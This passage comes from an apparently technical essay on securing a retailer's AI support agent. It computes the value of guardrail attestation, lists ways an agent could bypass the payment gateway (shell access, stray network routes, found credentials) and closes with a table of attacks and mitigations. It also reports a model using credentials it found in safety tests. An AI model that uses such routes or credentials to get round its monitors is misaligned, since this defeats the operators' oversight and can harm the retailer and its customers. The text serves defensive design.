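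How much this helps depends on the guardrail. Suppose 30% of developers secretly leave out a guardrail that catches 54% of unsafe messages, and that all developers' agents produce unsafe messages at the same rate. Requiring a proof of the guardrail would then cut the share of unsafe messages that get through from

0.7 × 46% + 0.3 × 100% = 62%

to 46%. The gain of 16 percentage points is simply the share of cheating developers multiplied by the guardrail's recall (0.3 × 0.54). A guardrail that caught 95% would give a gain of 28.5 points, from 33.5% to 5%. Attestation is therefore worth more when the thing it attests to works well, and it's worth nothing if the guardrail catches nothing.

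The same argument applies to tests of the whole agent, because attestation can show a payment provider that the agent is still running the parts the retailer tested, at least where the retailer can measure them. So the reply seems right, but it doesn't justify giving an agent more authority than its test results support.

### Ways around the enforcement point

Everything described so far assumes that the agent's actions pass through the checks. Nguyen and Husain call their set of checks a reference monitor, a checkpoint that every request must pass. But in two of their attacks, the insider and the hijacked office agent, the attacker bypasses the organization's front door and contacts an office's agent directly. None of the checks clearly improved the results for either attack.

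The support agent could bypass the retailer's gateway in several ways. It might have a shell (a tool for running operating-system commands) that lets it contact the payment service directly. Its machine might have a network route that the firewall was supposed to block. Or the agent might find a payment credential in a configuration file, a log or another program's memory. Agents do use credentials they find, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

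Hashes can't reveal such a gap if it was there when someone approved the configuration. If the approved container image includes a shell and a forgotten payment credential, its hash will match on every check, and an agent at level 0 will be able to use them to issue refunds.

The retailer can look for these gaps by running a test program in the agent's container before each release and regularly afterward. The program could try to start a shell, connect to the payment service without going through the gateway, and find credentials in files and settings. All these attempts should fail. But the program can find only the gaps it tests for, so there may be others even if every attempt fails.

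Keeping the payment credential in the gateway limits the damage from a gap the tests miss. The agent could still leak customer data through a forgotten network route, but it couldn't issue refunds. The retailer should also replace any credential that has ever been in an agent's container, because a copy may exist elsewhere.

A gateway's log won't show an action that bypassed the gateway. ATI links its log entries so that edits are detectable, but someone can still delete the most recent entries unnoticed because nothing records how many there should be. The retailer can catch both problems by comparing its log with the payment provider's list of refunds every day. A refund that appears only in the provider's list either bypassed the gateway or had its log entry deleted.

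### Results by type of attack

The middle column applies if the retailer hashes its prompt, tools and container, collects signed evidence from a TPM or TEE, and tests network access. The last column lists other measures that can prevent the attack or limit the damage.

| Attack | Verification of the runtime state | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt, local tool or container | Stopped, if the check covers the version in use | Read-only images |
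| Replaced model on the retailer's own servers | Stopped | Control over who can install models |
| Changed model behind a provider's API | Partly stopped; test questions reveal only large changes | Signed evidence from the provider, or a contract |
| Changed code on an outside tool server | Partly stopped, if the server provides attestation | Narrow, single-use leases |
| Change to the agent between the check and the action | Partly stopped; depends on the exposure window | A check at each refund |
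| Change to an order or account before the action | Not addressed | Conditional writes |
| Stolen token used from another machine | Partly stopped, if the service also requires attestation | Tokens tied to a key |
| Prompt injection | Not addressed | Lower permissions after reading untrusted text; refund limits |
| Harmful series of permitted actions | Not addressed | Daily totals and review |
| False report from a hacked host | Partly stopped; software flaws can defeat the hardware | Updated firmware and independent logs |
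| Physical attack on a TEE | Not addressed | A list of accepted machines in guarded locations |
| Connection diverted to another machine | Partly stopped; some methods of tying evidence to the connection fail | Checks on which machine is answering |
| Jailbroken or inaccurate guardrail | Not addressed | Independent tests and a second check |
| Harmful choice by an approved model | Not addressed | Limits based on the worst plausible run |
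| Shell, route or credential outside the gateway | Partly stopped; tests find only the gaps they look for | A payment service that accepts only the gateway's credential |
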